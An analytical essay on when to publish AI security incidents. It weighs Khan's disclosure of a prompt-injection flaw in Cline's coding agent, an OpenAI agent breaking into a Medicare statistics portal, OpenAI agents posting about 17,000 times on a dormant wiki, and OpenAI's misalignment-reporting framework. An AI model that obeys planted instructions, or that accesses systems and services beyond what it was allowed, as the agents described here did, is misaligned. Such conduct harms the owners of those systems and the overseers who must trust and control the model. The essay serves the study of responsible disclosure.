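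Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted bug report that contained planted instructions. Somebody had posted it on 27 January, New York time (28 January in UTC), almost two weeks before Khan published. The instructions closely matched some that Khan had used in his own tests. He had run those tests on a copy of Cline's code that he confirmed to Bargury was public, so anyone could have read the test reports from 2 January onwards. Bargury concluded that the attacker had probably found them by watching Khan's GitHub activity.

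The article appeared after the January attack, so it can't have been the attacker's source, and the matching wording is good evidence that the attacker had seen the test copy. The evidence that the same person published the package in February is weaker. But an attacker probably had the credential before the article appeared. Khan had noticed odd failures in Cline's overnight builds between 31 January and 3 February, which suggests that an intruder had already reached the release system. Someone who first read about the flaw on 9 February would have had about half an hour before Cline removed the agent.

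The failures also showed signs of Cacheract, a free tool for attacking automated build systems that Khan had released during earlier research. If the intruder did use it, then both the tool and the test copy, which were public, helped the attack. Cline and its users had not learned of the flaw from either one.

The article may still have influenced what the attacker did next. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have credentials for Cline that still worked. If the article prompted that email, publication led to a useful warning for Cline. The article might also have encouraged whoever held the credentials to use them before Cline cancelled them.

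Khan passed the warning on, and Cline wrongly replied on 11 February that it had cancelled all the old credentials. Rizwan (2026) explains the mistake in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account. Removing the agent closed the way in, but a copied credential keeps working until its owner cancels it. Cline had replaced the credentials for two stores that distribute its editor extension, but on npm it had deleted the wrong token. Staff then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but they didn't realise that the page didn't list the exposed one. Cline now has to test the old credential directly before it considers the job finished.

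Publication led to the fix. Khan had privately notified only Cline, which left his report unanswered for 39 days but responded to the article in half an hour. The article also reached Cline's users, whom Khan couldn't contact privately. He advised them to turn off automatic updates and to avoid updating the command-line tool until Cline had dealt with the risk. Cline said on 11 February that users didn't need to do anything, but those who followed Khan's advice for another week would have avoided the unauthorised package.

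The harm from publication is harder to estimate. Khan's article included working examples, which some readers might have tried on other projects that used a similar agent, but nobody seems to have counted such attacks. The article probably helped attackers less than it would have a few months earlier, because the company Aikido Security had already described this kind of mistake publicly.

If Khan had published in mid-January and Cline had reacted as quickly as it later did, the agent would have been gone before the attack of 27 January. Waiting did harm in this case because an attacker could read the details in Khan's public test copy for more than three weeks, while Cline's users didn't know there was a problem. If Khan had kept the copy private, the same delay might have done no harm.

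### The late notice about Medicare

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and opened files not meant for the public. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, about it on 10 September.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the break-in to the email. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed the break-in. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government later gave to parliament. At least 29 more days passed before anyone told the agency. OpenAI said it had spent this time "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister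 says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

OpenAI then sent its email to a public address for reporting security flaws. Although this is a normal way to report a flaw, it is a poor way to tell a government that OpenAI's agent has already used one. The agency's staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the message about a day and a half after it arrived. They took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, five days after the email. At that pace, if OpenAI had sent the email on 12 August, the agency would have taken the portal offline by about 17 August.

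Publishing in August would have been a bad substitute for that email. Only Services Australia could fix the portal, and an announcement that named it would have pointed attackers to a vulnerable government server. Leaving out the name would have been safer, but the agency might not have realised that it was the victim. In this case it would have been better to notify the agency privately but sooner, preferably by telephone.

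The delay seems to have done little direct damage. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". But OpenAI could not have been sure in August that the next person to find the flaw would do as little harm.

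Private notification worked much better with Artifactory, because JFrog answered and had fixes ready before the product's name became public. Publication could still help then, since customers had to install the fixes.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets out the same order for flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software. The first report is private, and publication usually waits for the vendor's consent. This suits a vendor like JFrog, but a researcher who waited for consent from one like Cline, which didn't answer for 39 days, might never publish. The policy allows exceptions, and an unresponsive vendor is an obvious candidate for one.

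### A calculation for three invented incidents

The figures in the table are invented, because nobody knows the real numbers of defenders and attackers precisely enough to decide actual cases by arithmetic. They can still show which assumptions the decision depends on. The table includes only defenders whom private notification would have missed and attackers who would not have learned the details elsewhere. It counts successful attacks over a year.

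| Incident | Defenders | Attacks prevented per defender | Attackers | Extra attacks per attacker | Effect of publishing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in widely used software, with a fix available | 10,000 | 0.02 | 50 | 2 | 200 − 100 = 100 fewer attacks |
| A theft of model weights by known methods | 40 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39 fewer thefts |
| Exact wording that still defeats a model's safeguard | 20 | 50 | 5,000 | 2 | 1,000 − 10,000 = 9,000 more misuses |

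The last column can't be compared across rows, because one stolen model might lead to more harm than thousands of misuses.

For the software flaw, the result depends on how many organisations install the fix because they read about it. If the vendor's own emails had already reached most customers, publication might lead only 4,000 more to install it, preventing 80 attacks but adding 100. The break-even point is 5,000 organisations. Software that updates itself could easily fall below that number, because its users get the fix without reading anything.

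In the second incident, the 40 defenders are smaller AI developers and suppliers that the large laboratories would not think to warn. Publication looks beneficial because groups capable of stealing weights already know the methods, so the report raises each group's chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points. If the report also revealed how much data the attackers took before anyone noticed, and this raised each group's chance by 5 points instead, the ten groups would commit 0.5 extra thefts in total. Publishing does more harm than good once the increase exceeds 4 points. The publisher could leave out that one fact and keep nearly all of the benefit.

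Public release does badly in the third incident because thousands of people could paste the wording into a chatbot. The 20 defenders are other developers whose models have the same weakness. They don't include the original model's developer, which has received a private report and can block the wording.

If the wording is already widely shared on forums, perhaps only 200 people would see it first in the report. Publishing would then cause 400 misuses and prevent 1,000, a net reduction of 600. The break-even point is 500 people. The result also reverses if the developer ignores the private report, as Cline did, because only publication would then get the developer to act. If its fix would prevent 20,000 misuses, publishing would lead to 1,000 + 20,000 − 10,000 = 11,000 fewer misuses.

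Another option for the third incident is to email the other 20 developers, which would remove most of the remaining reason to publish the wording. Doing the same for 10,000 organisations would require knowing who they are, and a message to that many people would probably leak anyway. Private notification is therefore a realistic alternative when the defenders are few and known, but much less realistic when anyone might be running the affected software.

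### Publishing in stages or in part

A publisher can also announce an incident at once and explain the method after a fix. For the invented software flaw, suppose that announcing the patch without the method persuades nine-tenths of the same organisations to update and halves the number of extra attacks. The announcement then prevents 180 attacks and adds 50, for a net reduction of 130, compared with 100 if the publisher releases everything on the first day.

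One objection is that AI can now fill in what the publisher left out, particularly when there is a patch to study. If agents rebuild the method within hours, withholding it might prevent only 5 of the 100 extra attacks. The staged release would then prevent 180 attacks but add 95, for a net reduction of 85, which is worse than publishing everything.

That objection is much weaker when outsiders have no patch to study, as with a company that repairs its own servers or with the Medicare portal once it was offline. The publisher can then announce the incident immediately and withhold the method, with some confidence that withholding it will help.

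Khan could have tried a staged release. In January he could have announced that Cline had not answered a report of a serious flaw, and advised users to switch off updates until it did. This would have put some public pressure on Cline without giving readers the working examples. But Cline could more easily have dismissed a claim without proof. Its code was also public, so a skilled attacker who heard about the flaw could have looked for it, perhaps with an AI agent.

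A public report could also include the lesson and permanently leave out the instructions. The main lesson of the Cline case is that an agent that reads text from strangers should not also be able to run commands. The maintainer of another project can act on that without seeing the wording that worked on Claude. The lesson alone is less useful to a developer that wants to test whether the attack would work on its own agent, although the developer could ask Khan for an example.

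Shevlane and Dafoe point out that leaving out code makes a publication harder to use for unskilled defenders as well as unskilled attackers. They suggest that publishers release defensive tools instead. For a flaw like Cline's, such a tool might check a project's settings for the same mistake. It would help a maintainer who had never heard of planted instructions, though an attacker could also run it on other people's public projects to find the vulnerable ones.

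Some security researchers think defenders need the attack code itself. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues that skilled attackers will write their own exploits whatever researchers publish, so withholding code mostly deprives defenders of it. With the code, security companies can almost immediately have AI write rules for detecting the attack. McKee concedes that unskilled attackers do run published code they don't understand.

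McKee is right that skilled attackers who would have written the exploit anyway should not count against publication. But unskilled attackers, whom he acknowledges, should count, and he gives no figures to show that they are the lesser danger. The benefit he describes also comes largely through companies that write detection rules, and researchers could send the code to many of those companies privately. Publishing it would then add a benefit only for defenders who write their own rules or buy from a company that did not receive the code. That could still be a large group if thousands of organisations run the flawed software.

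### Who decides what to leave out

Staged and partial release both let the publisher choose what to withhold, and the publisher is often the company that made the mistake. That company may withhold details because attackers could use them or because they are embarrassing. OpenAI's conduct raised this problem twice in late summer 2026.

The first case concerned DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there written by OpenAI's agents. The researchers had to rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The day after they published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

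According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as misalignment, meaning behaviour its models were not supposed to show, and that nobody had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web disagrees because it regards the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI had signed, as such a standard.

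An attacker would probably have gained little from knowing that agents had filled an abandoned wiki with posts, while other laboratories could have checked whether their own agents were doing something similar. On that comparison, the case for publishing was strong, so protecting OpenAI's reputation is at least as plausible a reason for the silence as protecting anyone's security. OpenAI may also have thought the episode unimportant.

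On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on earlier incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether it warrants disclosure. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes the three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
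| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | No fixed timetable |

The first two tracks are better than waiting for outsiders to find an incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that OpenAI can now publish before it finishes investigating or changes anything. One of the six incidents dated from October 2025, so the public heard of it almost a year later. But the clock presumably starts only when somebody flags the case, so the framework can't do much about incidents that nobody notices.

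Cases that affect another organisation generally go on the slow track. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these cases as soon as possible, which is a form of staged release. Taking longer makes sense for security, since the victim may still have a flaw to fix. But these incidents also embarrass OpenAI most, and an outsider can't tell from the delay whether security or embarrassment explains it.

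The Medicare breach was the second case. OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks but left it out of the six reports. The omission may well have been sensible, since the portal had gone offline only the evening before (in Australia). But readers could not have told from the reports that OpenAI had left something out, let alone judged whether it had a good reason.

Victims can also have reasons to prefer silence. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff saw news coverage of the six reports and asked whether OpenAI was going to publish the Medicare breach as well. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, replied that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". By then the portal had been offline for three days. The agency was still checking its logs, which is a legitimate reason to wait, but the government also had reason to be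 embarrassed, because it had just learned of the break-in from a daily sweep of an inbox. A rule that requires consent from the company and the victim does not protect the public when both would rather say nothing.

One way to test a publisher's motives is to ask what an attacker could do with each withheld detail. The agent's technique on the Medicare portal might work on other old government websites. The dates when OpenAI found the breach and told the agency would not help anyone break in, so OpenAI or the government could have released them as soon as the portal was offline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the main dates when he announced the breach later in September, but the detailed timeline, including the agency's delays, came out only on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents.

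A publication deadline would leave less to the publisher's discretion, but it has to allow time for the victim to be told first. If companies had to publish within 30 days of recording an incident, OpenAI would have had to publish the Medicare breach by 11 September, when the portal was still online. A safer rule would give companies a few days to tell the victim and longer to publish the dates, the number of victims and the kind of failure. The method could stay private for longer if an independent reviewer had read the full account and agreed that attackers could still use the method. OpenAI says it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. For now, its own staff decide when a slow-track investigation is finished.
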